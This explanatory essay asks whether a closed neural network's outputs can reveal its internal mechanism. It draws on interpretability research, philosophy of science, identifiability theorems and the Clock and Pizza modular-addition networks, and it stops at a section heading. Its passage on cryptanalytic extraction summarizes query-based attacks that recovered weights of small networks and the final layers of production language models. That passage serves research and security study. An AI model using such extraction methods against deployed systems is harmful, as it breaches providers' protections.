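# Whether a neural network's outputs can reveal its internal mechanism

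## Claims about a model's internal mechanism and what an outsider can observe

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts and steps turn an input into an output. Researchers in the field usually have access to the whole network, but the public often does not. Many of the best-known language models are closed, meaning the developer runs them on its own servers and outsiders can only send in text and read what comes back. Developers of closed models still publish claims about how those models work inside. Whether outsiders can confirm these claims from outputs alone matters to anyone deciding how far to trust them. The question is a version of an older problem in the philosophy of science, that of choosing between theories about things one cannot inspect.

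A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are numbers learned in training that stay fixed during use. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, for a particular input. The last layer produces *logits*, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax formula gives a token with logit z_i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers propose carries out a given behavior, together with their account of what each piece does. Anyone who has the network can read its weights and activations directly, but a circuit is a hypothesis about them that can be wrong.

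A neural network's function is the mapping from every possible input to an output or a probability distribution over outputs. Its *mechanism* is the internal steps and causal dependencies that produce those outputs, which includes both the algorithm and where in the network each step happens. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by repeated division. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21. A cruder method tries 462, 461, 460 and so on until some number divides both. The two methods give the same answer for every pair of positive whole numbers but share almost no steps.

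The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar division in 1982, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply it to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Marr's computational level covers what a system computes and why, his algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and his implementation level covers its physical realization. A neural network is implemented as matrix multiplication on computer chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about this level formally. The gaps in their knowledge are at the two levels above it. Marr's scheme has no obvious place for the question of where a step happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as part of the algorithmic level because they want each stage of an explanation to match a place in the network.

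*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), published by Anthropic in March 2025, reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a "shortcut". The researchers traced these steps in a more interpretable stand-in for the model, using a technique described in a companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), and then tested them in the model itself. When they suppressed the activity that represented Texas and switched on activity that represented California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

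An outsider cannot repeat that last experiment, because it requires altering the network's internals. They can send the Dallas prompt, and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and check for Austin and Sacramento. Both answers fit the two-step mechanism, but they also fit a memorized association between cities and capitals, a possibility that Lindsey and colleagues raise. Lindsey and colleagues also rely on outputs. They regard the effect of their interventions on the model's output as the most important check, partly because their technique guarantees that some of the effects on internal features will agree with the prediction. But those outputs come from the altered network, which an outsider cannot observe.

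### What an API returns in 2026

Outsiders use a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. The API returns sampled text but not the model's weights or activations. Providers restrict access to two intermediate kinds of evidence, the probabilities used to sample the text and the model's written reasoning.

Some APIs have returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, for the chosen token and a few runners-up. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so these values would show how far "Austin" was ahead of the runners-up. Judging by its developer forum, OpenAI now supports log-probabilities inconsistently. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported an error message that the API does not support them with reasoning models (models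 that write out intermediate working before they answer), although GPT-5.1 still returned some. A poster in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dated the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and suspected OpenAI of hiding special tokens by altering even the log-probabilities it did return. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user asked why a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed and learned that Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint did not yet support log-probabilities. The answer did not cover Google's own interface or its later models.

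Without log-probabilities, an outsider can still estimate token probabilities by running the same prompt many times, provided the API samples from the unmodified distribution. For a probability near one half, a thousand runs give an estimate within about three percentage points. Rare tokens require more runs. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs.

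A model's written reasoning has become harder to get. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that no setting now returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries, and on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 the thinking field is empty by default. On several of these models, a request to include the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise describes internal reasoning tokens that precede the response. In an undated copy of its documentation on a mirror site, where the sample code calls the older model o4-mini, OpenAI offered a summary of these tokens but withheld the raw ones. OpenAI does give developers the raw reasoning of its open models, expressly for analysis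 and safety research, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Outsiders can still learn a little about hidden reasoning. Anthropic bills for every reasoning token, so the bill shows roughly how long the reasoning was, and a reply without a thinking block means that the model answered directly. Claims like the Dallas one concern steps inside the network, not steps the model writes down. A long hidden text before "Austin" would leave room for two written steps, but its length wouldn't show whether the activations also went through two steps.

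Even a model's full reasoning text would be more output. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the question is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the sample summary of the model's reasoning goes through Euclid's divisions in order. If the summary is accurate, the model used Euclid's method in its written reasoning, but this leaves open how the network produced each remainder.

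Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, a network that returns a probability distribution over next tokens, from a language model system, the software around it. That software includes the sampling rule, the tools, the automatic prompts, and sometimes several models. Mechanistic explanations are about the model, but an outsider using an API interacts with the system.

### From matching outputs to a mechanism

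Completing the Dallas prompt with "Austin" and the Oakland prompt with "Sacramento" does not prove that a model works in two steps. An outsider might argue that a two-step model would give both answers, that this model does, and that it therefore works in two steps. With M for the mechanism and O for the outputs, this argument has the form "M implies O; O; therefore M". Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because something other than M may also imply O. The valid form is "M implies O; not O; therefore not M". Adding the premise that only M produces O would make the outsider's argument valid, but the conclusion would then depend on that premise, which is not safe to assume because networks that learn the same task can end up with different algorithms.

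In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examined the same step in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that compares artificial networks with brains. They used sentences from published papers to reconstruct the rule that if a model correlates with human behavior or brain data, then it does what humans do. Given this rule, the argument from a good correlation to a shared mechanism is valid, so the fault must lie in the rule. One of their two reasons for rejecting it is multiple realizability, which means that very different mechanisms can perform the same input-output mapping. Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital, where examining one would not show you how the other works.

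Guest and Martin's other reason is that the neuroscientists do not believe the rule themselves. If a good correlation implied that a network does what people do, then a clear failure to do what people do should count against the correlation. Networks do fail in this way. For example, tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Yet researchers respond that the network needs different training or some extra component, and they keep the comparison with the brain. For Guest and Martin, the sound conditional goes from mechanism to data: if the model does what people do, it will correlate with the data. Inferring a shared mechanism from a good correlation therefore affirms the consequent.

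Researchers in that field may not have meant to offer a deduction. In some of the papers that Guest and Martin quote, the claim is only that a model "may" provide a good analog, and Guest and Martin accept that this wording makes the inference probabilistic. They add that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. An inference of this form can't make its conclusion certain, but they acknowledge that evidence can still support it, since one proposes a mechanism and then collects data that support it or fail to.

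Outputs support a claim about a model's mechanism more strongly when they would be more surprising without that mechanism. The answer "Austin" provides very little support, because a model that had memorized it would produce it too. Similarly, a hypothesis that would have fitted either of two results gains no support from fitting the one that occurred. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Massaro's 1988 warning that a single network model can simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes.

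A closed model is in one respect easier to study than the brain, because Anthropic has Claude's weights and can run an experiment that could refute its own claim, whereas nobody has the brain's specification. Outsiders are limited mostly by lack of access. But networks are hard to understand even with full access. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample.

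### Two forms of underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts. Philosophers distinguish a holist form, which concerns failed predictions, from a contrastive form, which concerns successful ones.

The holist form goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. It holds that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions. If a proposed mechanism M and assumptions A together imply an output O, and O does not occur, then M or A is false. Suppose an outsider tells Claude 3.5 Haiku that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and gets "Austin". The two-step mechanism seemed to predict "Houston". A defender can reply that the shortcut determined the answer on this prompt, or that the model disregarded a premise it had learned was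 false. Perhaps the version behind the API is not the one Anthropic studied, or the provider had added its own instructions. None of these replies is obviously an evasion. Lindsey and colleagues did report a shortcut, and they say that their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So even the valid argument from a failed prediction to a false mechanism is less decisive than it looks.

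In the contrastive form, the predictions come true but don't settle which mechanism the model uses, because a rival mechanism would produce the same outputs. The two-step mechanism and the memorized list both give "Austin". The ambiguity may be temporary. If the two mechanisms differ on some prompt that nobody has sent yet, sending it will favor one of them, though the problem with auxiliary assumptions still applies. If they agree on every possible prompt, as the two methods for the greatest common divisor agree on every pair of numbers, no collection of answers can show which one the model uses.

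### Behavioral and explanatory faithfulness

Interpretability researchers have called explanations "faithful" by two different standards, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate. An explanation has *behavioral faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its steps also match the model's internal steps. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation assigns intermediate activations s_i to each layer i, and it is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that these closely match the model's actual activations x_i on inputs from D.

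A list pairing cities with state capitals would be behaviorally faithful to Claude 3.5 Haiku on every Dallas-type prompt the model gets right. If Lindsey and colleagues are correct about the Texas step, the list is explanatorily faithful at most as a description of the shortcut.

The definition assumes that the model contains a single correct explanation for others to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They say that anyone who rejects the idea can compare only behavior. "Closely match" also needs a measure and a tolerance, and they concede that both depend on the explanation's purpose. A rough explanation may be good enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing its safety. Anthropic's graphs fall some way short of a full match. The stand-in model has 30 million features, leaves errors that its makers cannot interpret, and copies the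 attention patterns (which govern how information moves between tokens) from the original without explaining them.

An outsider can measure behavioral faithfulness on as many prompts as they can pay for, but measuring explanatory faithfulness requires the activations x_i, which stay on the developer's servers.

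## What the complete input-output function fixes and what it leaves open

An outsider sees only a sample of a model's behavior, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The complete input-output function would give the exact probability of every next token after every possible prompt. Psychologists and computer scientists argued decades ago that even complete knowledge of a system's input-output behavior would leave much about its mechanism open. More recently, researchers using ideas from cryptography have worked out the weights of some networks almost exactly from outputs alone. These findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the tester knows and can do.

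### Weight changes that no output reveals

ReLU, the function max(z, 0), leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden units A = ReLU(x − 1) and B = ReLU(4 − x), and the output 3A + 2B. When x is 2, A is 1 and B is 2, so the output is 7.

Swapping the order of the two units, along with their weights, doesn't change the output, which is still a sum of the same two terms. The output also stays the same if A's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by 10, giving ReLU(10x − 10), and its outgoing weight is cut from 3 to 0.3. At x = 2, A's activation is then 10 instead of 1, but its contribution is still 0.3 × 10 = 3. This works at every x because ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. It fails for negative c because flipping the sign changes which inputs switch the unit on.

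Every ReLU network allows both operations. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only in these ways as equivalent, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls the operations trivial symmetries. A layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orders, and each unit can take any positive scale. These symmetries limit claims about mechanisms only slightly. Outputs can't show that the unit in position 17 does a certain job, only that some unit does, and they can't show that A responds ten times as strongly as B. But every version of the network computes how far x lies above 1 and how far it lies below 4.

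Some networks have further ambiguities. The function f(x) = x is equal to ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and also to ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1. The units switch at x = 0 in the first network and at x = 1 in the second, and reordering or rescaling the units cannot move these points. In each network the two bends cancel, so the output is a straight line that doesn't reveal where the units switch. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) show that networks with additional symmetries form a set of positive measure, so weights drawn at random from, say, a normal distribution have a nonzero probability of producing one.

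### Lookup tables, calculations and unrolled loops

Networks with quite different mechanisms can agree too. Take three bits p, q and r, and ask whether the number of ones among them is odd, a property called parity. One network answers from a table. It has a hidden unit for each of the four odd patterns, 100, 010, 001 and 111:

ReLU(p − q − r), ReLU(q − p − r), ReLU(r − p − q), ReLU(p + q + r − 2)

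Each unit equals 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the other seven, and the output is the sum of the units. Another network counts the inputs that equal 1. All its hidden units depend only on this count, s = p + q + r, and its output is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2), which equals 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3.

These networks agree on all eight inputs. The counting network has no unit that tells 100 from 010, whereas the table stores each pattern separately, so anyone who could read the activations would see the difference. For 30 bits, a table of this kind needs about 537 million units and the counter needs 30. A tester who knows that the network is small can therefore rule out the table, but has to learn the network's size from something other than its outputs.

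A network can also compute parity with a loop. A *recurrent network* reads its input one item at a time and feeds its internal state back in at each step. For parity, the state can be a single bit that flips whenever the network reads a 1. An engineer can *unroll* this loop for 100 steps by laying out 100 copies of the update as successive layers, each passing its result to the next. The result is a feed-forward network, in which information moves only from input toward output, and it gives the same answer as the recurrent network on every string of 100 bits. The recurrent network can process a 101st bit but the unrolled network has no layer for it, so the two match only up to the length the engineer chose.

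Whether the twin has a different mechanism depends partly on the level of description. It performs the same updates in the same order, so one could call the two networks the same at Marr's algorithmic level. But they differ in where each step happens, because one network reuses a single set of units for every step and the other uses a separate copy for each. This difference matters for claims that a model keeps a running state in a particular place.

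In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a feed-forward chain. The two have identical output probabilities when an experimenter sets the input and reads the output at the delay at which they respond. No number of such trials will distinguish them, though recording one interior unit quickly does. In the recurrent network, the input affects the output through every other unit, while in the chain it does so along a single path. They quantify this difference with *integrated information*, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. They also report a proof that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with zero integrated information and the same input-output behavior at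 any chosen horizon.

Consciousness researchers know this as the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward in 2019 against theories that tie consciousness to feedback loops. If such a theory is right, the unrolled network lacks consciousness but gives exactly the same reports as the original, so reports cannot be evidence for the theory. The same argument applies to any property that a system has because of its loops.

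He and colleagues found that partial access to the internals can leave a similar ambiguity. In parity networks with several unrecorded units, even long recordings of the other units can't determine each hidden unit's reliability, because the recordings depend on those reliabilities only through their product. A ReLU network's output similarly depends on the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Setting one hidden unit by hand removed the ambiguity in the parity networks.

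### The smallest machine with a given behavior

A machine's input-output behavior determines some facts about its internals, and for finite automata we know exactly which ones. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol, and an output for each state. An automaton that computes parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd, needs two states, EVEN and ODD, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. Another automaton could count the 1s in fours, moving through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and output "odd" in states 1 and 3. It gives the same answer as the first on strings of every length, so unlike the unrolled network, it doesn't fail beyond some length.

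The smallest automaton can be found by grouping input strings. Two strings belong together if they give the same answer whatever symbols follow. The strings 1 and 111 belong together because any continuation changes both answers in the same way. The strings 1 and 11 do not, because their answers already differ. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that these groups are the states of the minimal automaton. Any machine with the same behavior needs at least one state per group, and if it has exactly that many, it is the minimal automaton with its states renamed. Merging states 0 and 2 of the four-state counter into EVEN, and states 1 and 3 into ODD, gives the minimal automaton.

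So the complete behavior determines the smallest machine that produces it, up to the names of its states, but not which machine someone built. A finite set of test strings determines the smallest machine only if the tester also knows an upper limit on the number of states. The four-state counter keeps track of whether the count is 1 or 3, though this never affects its output. A researcher who inspected its states and reported that it counts in fours would be right, but no output could confirm the report.

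Any automaton that computes parity must be in different states after even and odd strings, so an outsider can infer this distinction without looking inside. The guarantee is weaker for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, because its attention mechanism can look back at earlier tokens, which lets it leave a string's parity uncomputed until a question about it arrives. Similarly, a model that completes both the Dallas and Oakland prompts correctly must treat them differently somewhere, but it need not represent the state of Texas to do so.

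### Anderson's mimicry argument and the replies

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s in a dispute over mental imagery. Some held that people store images in a picture-like format, and others that they store sentence-like descriptions. In 1978 John R. Anderson argued in *Psychological Review* that psychologists could not use behavioral data to decide between the two views. To predict behavior, a theorist must specify both a format and the processes that write, transform and read it, and can therefore switch to another format and adjust the processes to compensate.

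The construction takes a few lines. Suppose a theory has an encoding step E that turns a stimulus s into a representation, a process T that transforms the representation, and a decoding step D that turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(s))). Let g translate this format into another one and g⁻¹ translate back. The rival theory then uses

E\*(s) = g(E(s)), T\*(r) = g(T(g⁻¹(r))), D\*(r) = D(g⁻¹(r)).

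When the three run in sequence, each g⁻¹ cancels the g before it, so the response is still D(T(E(s))). The function g only has to be one-to-one, so that the new format keeps every distinction in the old one. Rescaling a ReLU unit is a small example, where g multiplies an activation by ten and the next layer's weight undoes it.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn published replies in 1979. One objection to this kind of mimicry is that the rival process, read literally, translates back, runs the original process and translates forward again. It therefore depends on the theory it competes with, and the extra work should take time or memory. Pylyshyn also thought that matching the input-output function was too weak a requirement. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic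 operations. He wanted strong equivalence from a psychological theory.

Response times are one way to test for strong equivalence. They could, for example, distinguish the two methods for finding a greatest common divisor. Euclid's method needs 13 divisions for 610 and 377 but only 2 for 462 and 461. The cruder method, which counts down from the smaller number, needs 377 attempts for the first pair and 461 for the second. Someone using Euclid's method should therefore be slower on the first pair, and someone using the cruder method should be slower on the second, even though both methods give the answer 1 for both pairs.

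The best-known timing result in the imagery dispute came in 1971, when Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the larger the angle between two drawings, the longer people take to judge whether they show the same object. The picture theory explains this with a mental image that rotates at a steady speed. A description theory can match it by updating the description in steps of a few degrees, each taking the same time. Since nobody knew independently how long the basic mental operations take, theorists could choose durations that fit the data. Timing can rule out a particular pairing of format and process, but ruling out a format altogether is much harder. Anderson himself allowed that physiological data, which come from inside the brain, might settle the matter.

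These replies rely on evidence from outside the input-output function, so they do not show that the function reveals the algorithm. Much of that evidence is also weak for language models. A standard transformer passes each token through the same layers, so producing "Austin" takes the same number of layers whether the model goes through Texas or recalls a memorized pair. Response time also depends on server traffic and hardware. Processing limits are more useful. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it must produce a token, so an outsider who knows the number of layers can rule out any proposed mechanism that needs more steps.

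### When outputs determine the weights

The two-unit network also shows how outputs can determine weights. The graph of 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(4 − x) has slope −2 up to x = 1, slope 1 from there to x = 4, and slope 3 afterwards. Each bend marks the input at which a unit switches on or off. The slope changes by 3 at the first bend and by 2 at the second, and each change equals the unit's outgoing weight multiplied by the size of its incoming weight. The slope on the far left then shows on which side of its bend each unit is active. Any network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and an output bias that computes this function is therefore the same network, up to the order and scale of its hidden units. It has seven weights and biases, but each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the output, so the function determines only five independent quantities. These correspond to the positions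 of the two bends, the two changes of slope and the height of the graph.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide, the functions the network can compute vary in as many independent directions as it has parameters, minus one per hidden unit. They also prove that each of these architectures has an open set of weights that the function determines up to the order of the hidden units and the scale of their weights. Because the set is open, any small enough change to the weights of one of these networks gives another network in the set, so these networks are not isolated exceptions. The theorem does not establish how much of the weight space they fill.

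Earlier results covered fewer architectures. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that for networks with S-shaped activation functions, outputs determine both architecture and weights up to trivial changes. In a 2020 paper, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a version for ReLU networks. Rolnick and Körding describe this result as covering every architecture, but according to Grillo and Montúfar, it applies to networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They also say it only distinguishes these networks from others with generic weights, which excludes a negligible set of exceptions.

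Rolnick and Körding worked from the boundaries in input space at which units switch, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the bends. They proved that if a network meets two conditions, these boundaries determine the number and size of its layers and its hidden weights and biases, up to order and scale, with a negligible set of exceptions. The function must bend at every boundary, which fails for the network that computes f(x) = x, and the boundaries of any two connected units must intersect. In experiments they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

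Ambiguity can remain even in networks that need all their units. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of such networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. The same architecture can contain both these networks and networks that their outputs determine completely, so a tester cannot tell from the architecture alone which case applies.

In a transformer, an attention head scores the earlier tokens using a matrix W, turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula, and adds up a contribution from each token using a vector v. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that the outputs of a single head determine W and v exactly, unless v is zero and the head contributes nothing. With several heads, the outputs don't always determine each head's W and v. If two heads have the same W, they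 give each token the same weight, so the outputs reveal only the sum of their contributions. For example, a head that adds 5 to the output and a head that subtracts 2 together produce the same result as heads that add 1 and 2.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how far this ambiguity extends for one attention layer that outputs a single number. Suppose we merge heads that share a W by adding their vectors, then drop any group whose sum is zero. The outputs on three-token inputs are enough to determine the remaining heads, up to their order. But W is the product of the query and key matrices, and the outputs never determine those two matrices separately. Interpretability researchers often describe heads one at a time, for example by claiming that one head promotes an answer while another suppresses it. A model's outputs may be the same whether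 or not such a claim is true.

### What researchers have recovered

The theorems establish what outputs determine in principle. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that this information can also be obtained in practice, at least for small networks. They recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits, with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 on the permitted inputs, and the recovered weights were within about two billionths of the true ones. For a network of 4,000 parameters, about 370,000 queries gave an even closer copy. They assumed that the tester knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and sees the complete output in high precision.

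Depth was a serious obstacle. A 2024 attack was reported to succeed on eight layers of 256 units, but it assumed that the absolute values of the weights were known. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that earlier complete attacks had barely got past the third layer. Their own attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units. The copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73 percent of the input space and larger elsewhere. By September 2026, Shen, Chen and colleagues, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), no longer needed to know the architecture in advance. They recovered the depth and layer widths of fully connected ReLU networks together with the weights.

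Attacks on production language models have recovered much less. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, for under $20. This confirmed that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The team recovered each matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation, and they prove that nobody can recover it exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output). They also explain that the ReLU results don't carry over to whole production models, which are far larger, take tokens as inputs, use other activation functions and attention, and return outputs of limited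 precision.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's full next-token probabilities determine its final hidden state, again up to a linear transformation. An outsider with all the probabilities could therefore recover one layer of activations, in unknown coordinates. Any linear function of the true state is also a linear function of the recovered one. But this is the last state before the logits, by which point the Texas step would be over, and outsiders seldom get all the probabilities.

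Getting further, even within the output layer, takes a lot of computation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered more of the layer's parameters, including its rotation, for a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They consider this infeasible for production models because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Going from 64 dimensions to ada's 1,024 would multiply the computing time by about 17 million.

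Interior blocks are easier to recover if the tester can query them directly. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) fed chosen vectors to single feed-forward blocks of small image transformers and read the blocks' raw outputs. They recovered the directions of the hidden units' incoming weights, up to sign and order, with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Rounding the outputs reduced the match considerably until they adapted the attack. A closed language model's API doesn't give this access, so the result applies more to partly opened systems than to chat interfaces.

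### Which assumptions decide

The weight-recovery theorems assume that a network belongs to a particular family, such as fully connected ReLU networks, and show that its outputs identify one member of that family. Anderson's argument and the automaton results allow a much larger family, which always includes a different mechanism that produces the same outputs. For example, a computer could store a ReLU network's output for every finite-precision input in a table, which the theorems exclude by assumption. For a real model, evidence that it belongs to the assumed family has to come from its developer or from something other than its behavior. Developers often withhold much of this evidence, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

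The permitted inputs matter as much. The table and the counting network for parity agree on all eight strings of bits, but if a tester may send fractions, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0 from the table and 1 from the counter. Researchers who recover weights rely on being able to send real numbers, which lets them examine closely where the function bends. A user of a language model can send only tokens, which are discrete like the bit strings. Some mechanisms that continuous inputs would distinguish therefore remain indistinguishable even to a tester who knows the model's response to every possible prompt.

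Imprecise outputs also limit what can be recovered in practice. Kim and Kim show that when outputs are slightly off, no single bound on the resulting error in the weights holds for all models, even when every head is distinct and contributes something. Probabilities estimated by repeated sampling fall far short of the precision of the 2020 attack. The theorems also exclude exceptional networks, or establish only that some open set of weights is identifiable. Training doesn't enforce those conditions, so a particular trained network may or may not meet them.

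Even if all the assumptions hold and an outsider recovers every weight, they still have to work out what algorithm the weights carry out. The counting network has incoming weights of 1, biases of 0, −1 and −2, and outgoing weights of 1, −2 and 2. The outsider would have to see from these numbers that the network adds up the ones in its input and that its output alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises. That is easy with three units and very hard with billions of parameters, where more than one account of the algorithm may fit the same weights. Lindsey and colleagues started with all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, as this outsider would, and still needed a stand-in model to find the Texas step.

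## Trained networks that solve the same task in different ways

People designed the parity table, the counter and the unrolled loop to give the same outputs as a different mechanism. Training might never produce such pairs. It could lead every network to the same solution, and a correct answer would then be good evidence of the mechanism behind it. Researchers have checked by training many networks on one task and examining their internal mechanisms.

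### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, so the inputs and the answer are whole numbers from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. The two networks they studied most closely both learned to answer correctly.

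A network of this kind learns an embedding, a list of coordinates, for each of the 59 numbers. In both networks, the embeddings arranged the numbers around several circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, so its position is (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, and k is a whole number that differs between circles. When k is 1, consecutive numbers are 6.1 degrees apart.

The two networks combine these positions differently. One uses an algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the two angles by means of the trigonometric identities

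cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This gives the point on the circle at angle w(a + b). The network then compares that point with the position of each candidate answer c by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The resulting logit is

Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

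The identities require multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the tokens' contents by weights computed from the tokens. The other network had constant attention weights, so only its ReLU units could combine the inputs nonlinearly. Multiplying two inputs is hard for ReLU units, but taking an absolute value is easy, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). That network learned what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm.

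The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. The identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2), and its counterpart for sines, put this midpoint at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The absolute value of the factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is large when the two points are close together on the circle and small when they are on opposite sides. The midpoint lies at angle w(a + b)/2, or at that angle plus 180 degrees if the factor is negative. Midpoints with the same answer therefore lie along one line through the center, and each answer gets a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

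The network still has to double the angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity, because it turns the extra 180 degrees into a full turn. The ReLU units do this approximately, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint, the absolute values discard the sign of the factor but keep its size, so the network ends up with a point at angle w(a + b) whose distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Comparing it with each candidate gives

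Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor does not depend on this way of doubling the angle. Any combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that treats x and y alike can be written as cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. A network that starts by adding the two embeddings will therefore have the factor whatever it does afterwards.

With k = 1, the number 10 sits at 61.0 degrees on the circle and 30 at 183.1 degrees. The Clock adds these angles to get 244.1 degrees, which is the position of 40. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint (−0.26, 0.41), which lies 0.48 from the center at 122.0 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 244.1 degrees again. Both choose 40, but the Clock gives it a logit of 1 and the Pizza algorithm a logit of 0.48. The Pizza algorithm's logit varies among pairs that add up to 40.

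| Inputs | Difference | Clock logit for 40 | Pizza logit for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 5 and 35 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

For 5 and 35 the midpoint is almost at the center, so this circle barely favors 40 over any other answer. The Pizza network therefore uses several circles. Its three main ones had k equal to 17, 3 and 44, with factors of 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 for 5 and 35, so the first and third can make up for the weak second one.

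### A difference that shows in the logits

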